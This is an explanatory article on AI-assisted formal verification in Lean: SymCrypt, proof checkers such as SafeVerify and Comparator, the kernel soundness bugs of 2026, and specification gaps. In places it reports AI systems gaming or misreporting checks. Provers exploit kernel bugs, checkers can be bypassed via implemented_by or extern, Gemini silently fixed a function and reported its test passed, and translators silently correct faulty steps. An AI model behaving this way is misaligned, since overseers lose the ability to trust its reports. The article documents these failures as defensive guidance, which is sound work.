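The most impressive use of the Rust route is Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, described in *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. Microsoft has complete proofs for its Rust versions of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, and SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints. Preview builds of Windows already use this code.

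Engineers write the Rust code as they normally would, and Aeneas translates it. Other specialists write a Lean specification that follows the public standard almost line by line, so reviewers can compare them side by side. The specification also runs as a program, which the team tests on official examples. The team then proves that the translated code meets the specification. Microsoft proved, for example, that a function called `ntt`, which transforms an array of 256 numbers in place, returns what the standard requires for every valid array. The team relies partly on small, human-reviewed models for low-level operations that use special processor instructions.

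AI agents write many of these proofs and help to draft the specifications. SymCrypt is close to an ideal case for an agent like Leanstral, because a public document defines exactly what the code must do. In Mistral's bug search, Leanstral had to guess what the code was meant to do, and most business software is closer to that case than to SymCrypt.

In the Ethereum project that Klaus and colleagues describe, the team worked on eight pieces of cryptographic code. In one, they proved that a calculation with 13 arithmetic operations never overflows and matches its mathematical definition, provided that all inputs are below a prime p with p² ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 1, which ensures that the product of any two inputs fits in 64 bits. For another function, they stated six theorems. The AI prover Aleph proved two of them, and the other four were still marked `sorry` when the team published its report.

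AI provers did well on simple arithmetic and on proofs that followed the structure of the code, such as checking each branch of an `if`. People still had to find loop invariants, choose the right algebraic facts from Mathlib and decide what to assume about outside code. The team admits its sample is small, but agents also had trouble finding invariants in Vero.

Amazon took the other route, starting its tool for adding statistical noise to private data as a Lean program with more than 12,000 lines of proof. According to the June talk from the Lean developers, the tool's sampler for one common kind of noise is more than twice as fast as the one in a standard library, so verified code need not be slow. The same talk describes Anneal, a Google project that lets programmers write Lean specifications in the comments of `unsafe` Rust code, and a plan to verify the Signal messaging protocol and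 its Rust implementation.

### The comparison with Dafny and Verus

The solver-based tools Dafny and Verus verify ordinary programs more directly, though programmers often have to add hints such as loop invariants.

| | Dafny | Verus | Aeneas with Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source program | Written in Dafny | Rust with annotations | Mostly ordinary safe Rust |
| Specifications and hints | In the code | In the code | In separate Lean files |
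| Who or what finds the proof | Mainly the solver | Mainly the solver | A person or AI agent, using Lean's tactics |

For a program that mostly does array indexing and simple arithmetic, a solver can save a lot of work. Lean is a better choice when the specification involves serious mathematics. Klaus and colleagues chose it because they wanted to connect Rust code to abstract definitions of cryptographic protocols, which the other Rust verifiers they considered don't do. Keeping the proof and the code in separate files also lets an AI agent work on the proof without touching the production code.

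The difference may be shrinking. Velvet is a Dafny-style verifier that runs inside Lean. According to the June talk, it used to be about three times slower than Dafny, but it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks after its developers moved it to a new framework. These results are preliminary and come from Lean's own developers. If they hold up, programmers could get much of Dafny's convenience while Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

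Leanstral is specially trained for Lean, so teams that use Dafny or Verus have little reason to choose it over a general coding model.

### Has anyone tested Leanstral on this kind of work?

There are no published results for Leanstral on Vero. Ye and colleagues tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the Ethereum team used Aristotle and Aleph. Microsoft doesn't name the agents that work on SymCrypt, and the optimisation runs on CompCert4Lean used GPT-6-astra. Mistral's two case studies therefore appear to be the only detailed public evidence of how well Leanstral verifies software, and neither compares it with another model.

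General agents have set a high standard. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, the theorems behind Iris, a system for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. The agent received no special proof strategy, only Rocq's error messages and up to thirty tries at each theorem. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the four core parts of Iris, and another 72 in an unfinished Lean version. Aeneas's developers plan to use the same kind of logic to support `unsafe` and concurrent code, so proofs like these may soon matter for ordinary Rust.

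Goedel-Code-Prover, a 2026 system cited in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, is an open alternative to Leanstral designed specifically for proofs about code. A team that needs open weights could try both on a few of its own functions, preferably including one with a difficult loop, because AI provers have most often needed help finding loop invariants.

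## How far can Lean's verdict be trusted?

Even when the statements and definitions are right, whether Lean is "a perfect verifier", as Mistral AI called it, depends on the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must be correct for a proof about a program to hold of the program as it runs. For a program written in Lean, this has several layers:

| Layer | Its job | What could go wrong |
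|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Checks each finished proof | A bug could let it accept a false theorem |
| Axioms | Supply what a proof may assume | An added axiom could be false, or could simply assume the result |
| Lean environment | Turns source text into terms for the kernel and records the results | A file could change what a name means, or record a theorem that the kernel never checked |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn definitions into a working program and manage its memory | The program could behave differently from the definition in the proof |
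| Hardware | Runs everything | A fault could corrupt a result |

A theorem of pure mathematics depends mainly on the first three layers, while a running program depends on all five. The division isn't strict, because the kernel is also a program and needs a working compiler, runtime and processor. Random hardware faults are the smallest worry, since repeating the check on another machine would almost certainly expose one.

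Lean's logic could also contain a contradiction, but this is unlikely. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results showing that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory, with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in that theory, so the realistic risks are in the software.

### The three standard axioms

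Stated formally, the three axioms behind ordinary Lean mathematics are these:

| Axiom | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | `(a ↔ b) → a = b` | Two propositions that imply each other are equal |
| `Quot.sound` | `r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b` | If a construction merges elements related by `r`, related elements become equal |
| `Classical.choice` | `Nonempty α → α` | If a type has at least one element, a proof may use one without saying which |

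For example, a mathematician can build the hours on a clock by merging whole numbers that differ by a multiple of 12. `Quot.sound` then makes 1 and 13 the same hour. `Classical.choice` supplies an element but no way to compute it, so proofs can use it but a running program can't.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls all three benign. If `#print axioms` lists anything else, the theorem holds only if the extra axiom does.

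### When a proof relies on compiled code

Native evaluation is the most common legitimate reason for an extra axiom. When a proof needs the result of a long calculation, the kernel can work through it step by step, but this may be very slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation. Mistral instructs Leanstral to avoid `native_decide`.

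The proof then depends on the compiler and on every handwritten, faster replacement for a library function. If a replacement gives a different answer from the original definition, Lean can prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

The security company Trail of Bits found such a mismatch in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and described it in September 2026 in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks beside the result. The trick was visible in the proof's list of axioms, which included one from `native_decide`.

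Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Among proofs, the mismatch affected only those that relied on native evaluation. A compiled program that used the function at such a position would also have contradicted any theorem about it, though hardly any real program would do so.

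### SafeVerify, check by check

A clean list of axioms doesn't show that the agent proved the right theorem or that Lean's records are intact. *SafeVerify*, the script Mistral adapted to judge Leanstral's training, tests for both by running four checks on compiled versions of the target file and the agent's submission.

1. **Replay.** SafeVerify sends every declaration in both files through the kernel again. Lean lets users write code that extends Lean itself, and such code can add a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check. Replaying exposes this. By default, SafeVerify doesn't replay the files that the submission imports.

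2. **Matching.** Each declaration in the target must reappear in the submission with the same name, type and kind, so a theorem can't become a definition. Definitions that don't depend on a `sorry` must also keep their bodies.

3. **Axioms.** The submission may use only the three standard axioms. This excludes unfinished proofs, home-made assumptions and native evaluation.

4. **Partial and unsafe definitions.** A `partial` function is one that Lean has not shown to finish. An endless loop can satisfy a requirement to return a number without ever returning one. An `unsafe` definition can bypass Lean's normal type rules. Mistral's copy describes rejecting both. The current README of the original *SafeVerify* has a separate option for rejecting partial definitions, so users of that version should probably switch it on.

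SafeVerify doesn't check for the keywords `implemented_by` and `extern`, which tell the compiler to run different code from the definition used in the proof. A function could therefore pass every check while the finished program runs something else. The README suggests searching the source for these keywords. SafeVerify also doesn't protect the user's computer. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, so the original's README advises compiling submissions in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine.

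Mistral has not explained what it changed in its copy. The copy's README lists the same checks as the original but lacks the sandbox advice and the newer options, perhaps only because Mistral copied an earlier version.

### lean4checker and Comparator

SafeVerify grew out of lean4checker, an older tool from Lean's developers that only replays declarations. With its `--fresh` option, it also replays the imports. Replaying can expose a theorem that skipped the kernel, but lean4checker has no target file, so it can't detect whether the agent proved an easier theorem than the one the user wanted. Lean has included lean4checker since version 4.28.0, under the name `leanchecker`.

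Comparator, from the Lean Focused Research Organization, is the strictest of the three. The user writes a trusted "challenge" file containing the theorem without its proof. According to Comparator's README, the tool builds the challenge and the submission in a sandbox and exports both. It then requires every declaration used in the theorem's statement to be identical in both, which defeats tricks such as the redefined `IsGreatest` that Lwin guards against. Finally, it checks the axioms and replays the submission through the kernel. Users can add a second kernel, *nanoda*, which an independent developer wrote in Rust.

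| | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays declarations through the kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the theorem with a trusted copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restricts axioms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Builds the submission in a sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Can use a second kernel | No | No | Yes |

In January 2026, after a bad proof got past SafeVerify, SafeVerify's developer agreed on Lean Zulip, the community's chat forum, that Comparator's approach is safer. Comparator has shipped with Lake, Lean's build tool, since Lean 4.35.0 was released on 12 October 2026, and can be run with `lake comparator`.

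The extra protection makes checking slower. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) ran both tools on 1,000 requests to Axiom Math's proof-checking service. SafeVerify took a median of 10.1 seconds and Comparator 95.7 seconds, and Comparator exceeded the ten-minute limit on 62 requests. On the other 938, Comparator always agreed with the service's own check, which skips the replay and takes about a second. SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that the other two accepted, because it misread the internal names of private helper theorems.

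This suggests that ordinary AI-written proofs seldom contain the more elaborate tricks. However, the quick check accepted only 58 of the 938. It could be wrong about as many as 5% of the proofs it accepts, and a sample of 58 might still contain no errors.

The choice between SafeVerify and Comparator also made little difference to the results on a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) first used SafeVerify and counted 147 conjectures solved by Claude Opus 4.8. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, which brought the total to 144. SafeVerify is a reasonable choice for training, where a model may submit thousands of proofs between updates. Comparator's extra minute and a half hardly matters to someone deciding whether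 to accept the result of an agent's overnight run.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

All these tools rely on a kernel, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in Lean's. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Both Lean and nanoda accepted the disproof, although it was invalid.

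De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel did not check some arguments in definitions of nested data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda instead had a different bug, which its developer had fixed about a week earlier. The disproof happened to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Comparator offered no protection on its own, because it used the same faulty kernel.

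There were several other *soundness bugs*, meaning bugs that could let Lean accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) list at least seven repairs to the kernel and the code closely around it, along with one to the runtime. These five have the clearest public descriptions:

| Date of repair | Fault | What would have caught an exploit |
|---|---|---|
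| 22 July | A missing check on some definitions | Comparator |
| 28 July | Unchecked arguments in nested data types | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | Remembered comparisons that could give inconsistent answers | nanoda |
| 21 August | A faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | Probably another kernel, lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A runtime error that could free memory still in use | nanoda |

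Exploiting any of these bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they cast little doubt on Mathlib or other work that people did in good faith. They matter more for AI-written proofs. OpenAI's internal models found the three August bugs, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find the first July bug. A model that learns from accepted proofs could find a similar bug by chance and learn to use it, much as DeepSeek's prover seems to have done with `apply?`. There is no public sign that Leanstral has done this.

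#### Are more kernels the answer?

Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames a design that puts too much into the kernel. He created Isabelle, one of a family of provers that don't need to store complete proofs. In those provers, the programming language stops code outside a small core from creating a theorem. Paulson also doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble, since he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a prover's own kernel had missed.

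Three weeks later, Lean's developers reported such a case. OpenAI's agent had built two false proofs from the bug in remembered comparisons, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda also accepted the false proof based on the faulty proposition test, and lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its developer had copied that part of the official kernel's design. A second kernel therefore helps, but less than a fully independent one would.

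Lean 4.35.0 includes four additional kernels. One of them, *con-leche*, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. The command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with all the kernels.

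The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. The known bugs probably didn't affect this check, though it may seem circular, because they required contrived input that an honest proof is unlikely to contain by accident. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche work incorrectly. To reduce this risk, the developers had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the translation implements the same checking algorithm.

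### Fuzzing a verified program

The Lean version of zlib that de Moura cites shows how compiled code can fail even when its proofs are sound. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing it with a Claude agent in spring 2026. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers then ran the program on more than 105 million inputs over about 19 hours.

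They found no memory errors in the application code, which is an excellent result for software that unpacks files from strangers. But they did find two other bugs:

- **A heap overflow in Lean's runtime.** When a program asks for an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the program asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round to 23, much as the addition did in the `varinteger` bug. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write far more than that into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
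- **A denial of service in the archive reader.** A ZIP file states how large its contents are, and the program requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file could therefore crash it. No theorem covered this part of the program.

Commenters on Hacker News objected to the post's title, saying that neither bug was in the code Lean had proved correct and that the overflow was in the runtime, not the kernel that checks proofs. Kirancodes replied that the whole program is a fair target, since someone who loses money to an overflow will not care which layer it was in. The commenters were right that the proof still holds, but kirancodes has the better argument for anyone deciding whether to install the program.

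Another commenter suspected that a runtime bug of this kind could be used to prove `False`, because so much of Lean runs on its own runtime. The memory bug that the developers repaired in August did make such a proof possible on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. A runtime fault can therefore break the kernel, although the zlib overflow and the string mismatch did not.

### Before accepting an agent's proof

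The Lean manual recommends different precautions for honest and malicious proofs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group, less because of the model's motives than because there is no reason to assume it avoided shortcuts. People often skip the precautions. OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers included Lean code for about 45% of them, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that in many cases nobody had systematically run the necessary tests.

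For a proof that matters, a user of Leanstral or any similar agent should take these steps:

1. **Fix the statement first.** Write the theorem and its definitions before the agent starts, and keep a copy that the agent can't edit. Cârstea and Oksanen (2026), in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, published their challenge file before the AI began work, with a script that lets readers confirm that it hasn't changed. For a famous theorem, use Mathlib's own statement if there is one, since its maintainers have already checked the translation.

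2. **Check the proof somewhere else.** Copy only the Lean source files out of the agent's workspace, and build them with a clean installation of Lean and Mathlib. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, do this for a benchmark of open problems, so an agent gains nothing by altering its own copy of the library. For the same reason, the agent's own report from the `lean_verify` tool isn't enough.

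3. **Run Comparator.** Allow only the three standard axioms, use the latest release of Lean, and switch on a second kernel that is also up to date. The Collatz disproof got past an old nanoda, but the current one would have stopped it.

4. **Test the compiled program.** Search the source for `implemented_by` and `extern`, and find out which parts have no theorems. Code that reads files or network data deserves the most attention, and fuzzing is a cheap way to examine it.

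These steps establish that the agent proved the stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the right one. Taking all of them for every small lemma would be excessive. If the user has read the agent's changes and they contain only ordinary tactics, a clean build and a check of the `#print axioms` output are probably enough.

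## Can a formal proof replace human review of AI-written code?

With Leanstral, a vibe-coder would ideally read the theorem, let Lean check the proof and never open the code. Max Tegmark of MIT describes much the same arrangement in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. The case for leaving the code unread has five premises:

1. The specification matches what people want.
2. The proof shows that the code meets the specification.
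3. The checker is sound.
4. The code in the proof is the code that runs.
5. Reading the specification costs less than reading the code.

Miranda regards this arrangement as *scalable oversight*, a way for people to supervise AI work that is too long or complex to check directly. De Moura expects it to suit much of the world's critical software. Their critics mostly accept that proofs work, but they doubt that people can write the right specifications, or that specifications would be easier to read than code.

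### An empty list is always in order

Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting function and specifies only that its output must be in order:

```lean
def InOrder : List Nat → Prop
  | []             => True
  | [_]            => True
  | a :: b :: rest => a ≤ b ∧ InOrder (b :: rest)

def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) : InOrder (badSort xs) := by
  simp [badSort, InOrder]
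```

`InOrder` requires each number to be no larger than the next. `badSort` ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no numbers out of order, so the theorem is true.

This mistake is easy to make. In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recommends property-based testing, which checks a general property on many generated inputs. The example test for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so `badSort` would pass. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* includes a 67-line Rust sorting program with a 336-line proof. The main theorem is that the program always returns an output of the right length. A program that returned the right number of zeros would also meet that specification.

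The usual remedy is to require the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same items the same number of times:

```lean
∀ xs, InOrder (sort xs) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

For whole numbers, this allows only one output, because the smallest number must come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. But if a shop sorts its customer records by age, two customers aged 40 can appear in either order. If the shop had already sorted the records by name, it would probably want to keep that order within each age, which requires another condition.

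The specification also allows a function that tries arrangements of the list until it finds one in order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so checking a billion a second could take 77 years. A limit on the number of steps, like the one Leanstral proved for AVL trees, would rule out such a function. Memory use needs a separate limit, which is harder to prove because it depends on how the compiler stores the data.

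Whether a function can have hidden side effects depends on the language. In Lean, a function from lists to lists can't normally write a file or send data over a network, because its type would have to show this. A Python function can do either without its name or inputs showing it. Even a function with no such effects can leak information through its running time. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives the example of encryption code that runs slightly faster or slower depending on the secret key. De Moura argues that tests and reviewers would miss this and that a proof would catch it, which is true if the specification requires constant running time.

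| Specification so far | A bad program that still meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list |
| It also contains the same items | Shuffles customers of the same age |
| It also keeps ties in their original order | Takes 77 years |
| It also stays within a limit on steps | Runs out of memory |
| It also stays within a limit on memory | Leaks secrets through its timing |

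A good reviewer would object to most of these programs without a list. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* raises the same problem about its own, much longer specification of sorting: how does anyone know they have specified "enough"? For sorting, the answer is that many people have thought about it for decades. One good specification can also go in a library for everyone to use, but a company's refund policy has neither advantage.

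### The specification gap

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a person wants and what the formal specification requires. It often begins with an ambiguous request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another expects 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Writing a formal specification forces a choice between them, but only the user knows which is right.

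Experts can miss a gap in a specification even when they are looking for one. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it because it doesn't require every shared element to appear in the result. An automated check found this gap. Across the whole evaluation, such checks found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

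Weak specifications are fairly common even in research benchmarks. Feng and Sergey report that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code are weak (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, Proofs and Intuitions blog, 2026). Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues inspected a random sample of their translated specifications and found a handful with trivial solutions (*A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025). Some had lost a condition in translation, and in others the human author had left one out.

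Mathematical benchmarks may be worse. *Ground False* audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a collection based on textbook exercises, and found 104 that were false and another 100 that did not match the original exercise. As described earlier, Sosso and colleagues questioned half of the entries in a benchmark of programs. An ordinary team's first specifications are unlikely to be much better, though a team that relies on a specification every day has more chances to notice its errors.

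De Moura replies that trying to prove a theorem exposes wrong assumptions, because they lead to unprovable goals. This works when a specification is too strict. If it requires every number in a sorted list to be larger than the one before, the input 5, 5 makes the proof fail. The 36 false alarms in Mistral's bug search were discovered in much the same way. But a specification that is too loose only makes the proof easier, as in the one-line proof about `badSort`.

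### From the theorem to the running program

There is good evidence that code proved to meet a specification does so in practice. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites a test of several C compilers with a tool that generates random programs. The tool found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both very widely used, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

A theorem applies only when its assumptions hold, and these are easy to overlook. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk, notes that the zlib theorem's limit on file size is missing from the plain-language requirement that decompression should return the original data. In the LessWrong post *Formal Methods are not Slopless*, von Hippel and co-authors warn of a worse case, in which someone proves that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behavior, but only for programs that finish. The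 theorem would be of little use for a program that might run forever.

It is less clear whether a system built from verified components is itself correct. De Moura argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. A commenter on the programmers' forum Lobsters, discussing *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, called this a mistake. De Moura is right about the properties in the shared specification. If one component needs a sorted list, a proof about the whole system must show that another component supplies one. But a system can also fail in ways that no component's specification covers. For example, two components that each release every lock they take can still wait for each other forever if they take the same two locks in opposite orders.

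The proof checker is a smaller concern, because exploiting the kernel bugs of 2026 required contrived input. A more likely problem is that the running program differs from what the proof covers, as the runtime overflow in the verified zlib showed.

A related difficulty, which Livshits calls the "boundary problem", is that verified code still has to work with unverified databases, caches and libraries. Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of the Python testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that there are substantial gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. Von Hippel and co-authors give the example of a nuclear reactor's controller. Proving that the controller keeps the reactor safe requires a description of how the reactor behaves, which someone then has to review.

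These are strong reasons to test the finished system, but weaker reasons to prefer code review. Reviewers also read source code rather than observe the machine's behaviour, so they are no better placed to spot a fault in the runtime or the reactor.

### Are specifications shorter than code?

A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of verified code wrote, without giving a source, that a formal specification in Lean is typically 10 to 50 times shorter than the code it covers. If this were generally true, it would be a very good reason to read the specification instead of the code.

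Most published measurements are of proof length. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that compiles programs while they run. It has 6,500 lines of C and about 485,000 lines of Lean, a ratio of about 75 to 1. Nobody would want to review that much proof by hand, but these figures don't measure how much a person has to read.

The few figures on specifications are much less favourable than the commenter's:

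- In *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), about CompCert, the compiler's code makes up 14% of about 37,000 lines of Rocq, and specifications make up 10%. That is roughly 5,200 lines of code and 3,700 of specification, so the code is only 1.4 times longer.
- *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) reports that implementation, tests, specifications and helper code for the proofs were on average of similar size.
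- *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) gives about 7,700 tokens of annotation for 2,500 tokens of C. Some of the annotation probably only helps the prover, so this overstates the length of the specification.

None of these comes close to a ratio of 10. The CompCert figure is somewhat unfair because many of its specifications describe intermediate languages that matter only inside the compiler. Someone who just wants to trust the compiler needs only the definitions of C and the machine's language, which other projects can reuse, although a formal definition of C is still long.

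A specification can be far shorter when it relates a program to itself or to another program. The zlib theorem takes a few lines, while AI Engineer puts the proof at 32,000 lines. But if the compressor and decompressor implement the zlib format incorrectly in the same way, the theorem could still hold even though no other program could open the files. Someone has to check the format separately, and the Lean version did pass the original library's tests. A theorem that a fast program always gives the same output as a slow one fits on one line, but the reader also has to understand the slow program. Miranda accepts that a person has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

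Line counts also don't measure how hard each line is to read. Livshits thinks writing specifications probably takes much more intellectual work per line than writing code. For a messy real-world application, he expects the specification to be longer and harder to write than the program, which he calls "specification inversion". Another Hacker News commenter compared formal specifications to earlier substitutes for programming, such as diagrams from which a tool generated the code. Those substitutes became one more thing to maintain. But programmers also maintain Python, which is still much easier to read than machine code, so the extra maintenance isn't a decisive objection.

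The strongest argument for specifications may be that people don't have to reread them. If an AI rewrites a function ten times to make it faster, a person can read the specification once and let Lean check all ten versions. This works only while the requirements stay the same. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong post mostly about proofs, also notes that many changes to ordinary software alter the specification too, for example by changing the output format. Proof therefore saves more reading on optimisation and tidying than on new features.

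### When an AI drafts the specification

Most people who vibe-code can't write Lean, so an AI would have to draft the specification for them. De Moura argues that the company that supplies the AI should not also supply the verifier, because of the conflict of interest. Mistral doesn't control Lean, so Leanstral's proofs meet that condition. But if Leanstral drafts the specification, the same model produces both the work and the standard for judging it.

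von Hippel and co-authors describe what can go wrong. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked for a property-based test of it. Gemini corrected the function while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

*Autoformalization* is the machine translation of ordinary language into formal statements. People can use it to find mistakes only if the translation preserves them. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to maths problems and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it wrong. Eight AI systems then translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or disprove every translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a wrong step, the translator had changed the step's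 meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call "silent correction".

In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version replaced the correct value 45 with 51. A translator called Kimina made x a real number in the correct step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the wrong step became a true theorem, as in the earlier example with x + 1 = 0.

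All four specialised translators did this often. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, was also the most prone to silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it considerably less. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training causes this, since developers tune the specialised systems to produce statements that are correct and provable. The test probably underestimates the problem, because it can't detect a translation that means something different but happens to be true, or a silent correction that the prover fails to prove.

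The study didn't include Leanstral or any software specifications, but the same thing could easily happen with software. Suppose a shop owner asks for a discount that grows with order size but types two of the percentages the wrong way round. An AI that swaps them without saying so may well have guessed correctly, but the owner never learns that there was a decision to make.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Such systems may drop an assumption, change a type, claim too much or swap the order of "for every" and "there is". In software, that swap can turn the description of a normal login system, "for every user, there is a password that opens their account", into the description of a security hole, "there is a password that opens every user's account".

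Lean can't help with any of this. *ProofGate* audited 635 proofs by two AI provers. All of them passed the kernel-level check, but on one set of problems, a measure of textual similarity flagged 15.2% of the statements as poor matches for the originals. That measure is crude, but MAGENTA's results also suggest this kind of mismatch. When it ran without a judge, 45.5% of its proofs had wrong answers.

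Sometimes even experts can't tell whether a translation is right. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four specialists spent about eight person-months annotating a benchmark, and some of its items can't be judged from the statement alone. A phrase like "active customer" in a software request would have the same problem.

### Testing the specification

One remedy is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* applies this to Texas traffic and wildlife laws. Its system formalises a rule, translates the result back into English, formalises that English and uses a logic tool to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to find and repair the faulty step. If they agree, the translation is probably faithful, but the model may have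 made the same mistake both times. For example, it could twice read "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number when the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely.

Another approach is to test the specification before there is any code. Lahiri recommends checking that it accepts correct examples and rejects altered ones. For a sorting function given 3, 1, 2, the correct output is 1, 2, 3. Here are four altered outputs:

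| Output | "In order" only | In order and a permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 1, 3 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 2, 1 | Rejects | Rejects |

The weak specification rejects only one of the four wrong outputs, which shows that it is incomplete. These checks take little effort, and Sergey (2026) says that testing was surprisingly better than symbolic methods at finding faults in AI-written Lean specifications. In a conference keynote, Kim (2026) recommends using both proof and testing on each candidate property, with a proof to establish whether it is correct and tests to check whether it holds in the real system.

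Examples also let users take part without reading Lean. TiCoder, a research system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but choosing the right output seems a much more realistic task for a vibe-coder than checking quantifiers.

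A prover can look for gaps as well. Call a function acceptable if it meets the specification. An agent could try to prove that two acceptable functions sometimes give different answers:

```lean
∃ f g, Meets f ∧ Meets g ∧ ∃ xs, f xs ≠ g xs
```

For the "in order" specification, the agent could use `badSort` and a proper sorting function to prove that two acceptable functions can disagree, and the user would see at once that something is wrong. With the permutation condition added, the agent could instead prove that all acceptable functions on lists of numbers agree. Leanstral 1.5 should be well suited to this, because it was trained to disprove statements as well as prove them. The challenges in Vero already use proofs to find faults in specifications.

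None of these methods would help with a requirement that nobody thought to mention. The examples only test what the user has in mind, and the two functions in the last method may differ in ways that don't appear in their outputs, such as speed.

### What else reviewers do

Checking that code works is only part of a reviewer's job:

| What a reviewer asks | Can a proof take over? |
|---|---|
| Does the code meet the stated requirements? | Yes, for every input that the theorem covers |
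| Can it overflow or read past the end of an array? | Yes, if the formal model includes these failures |
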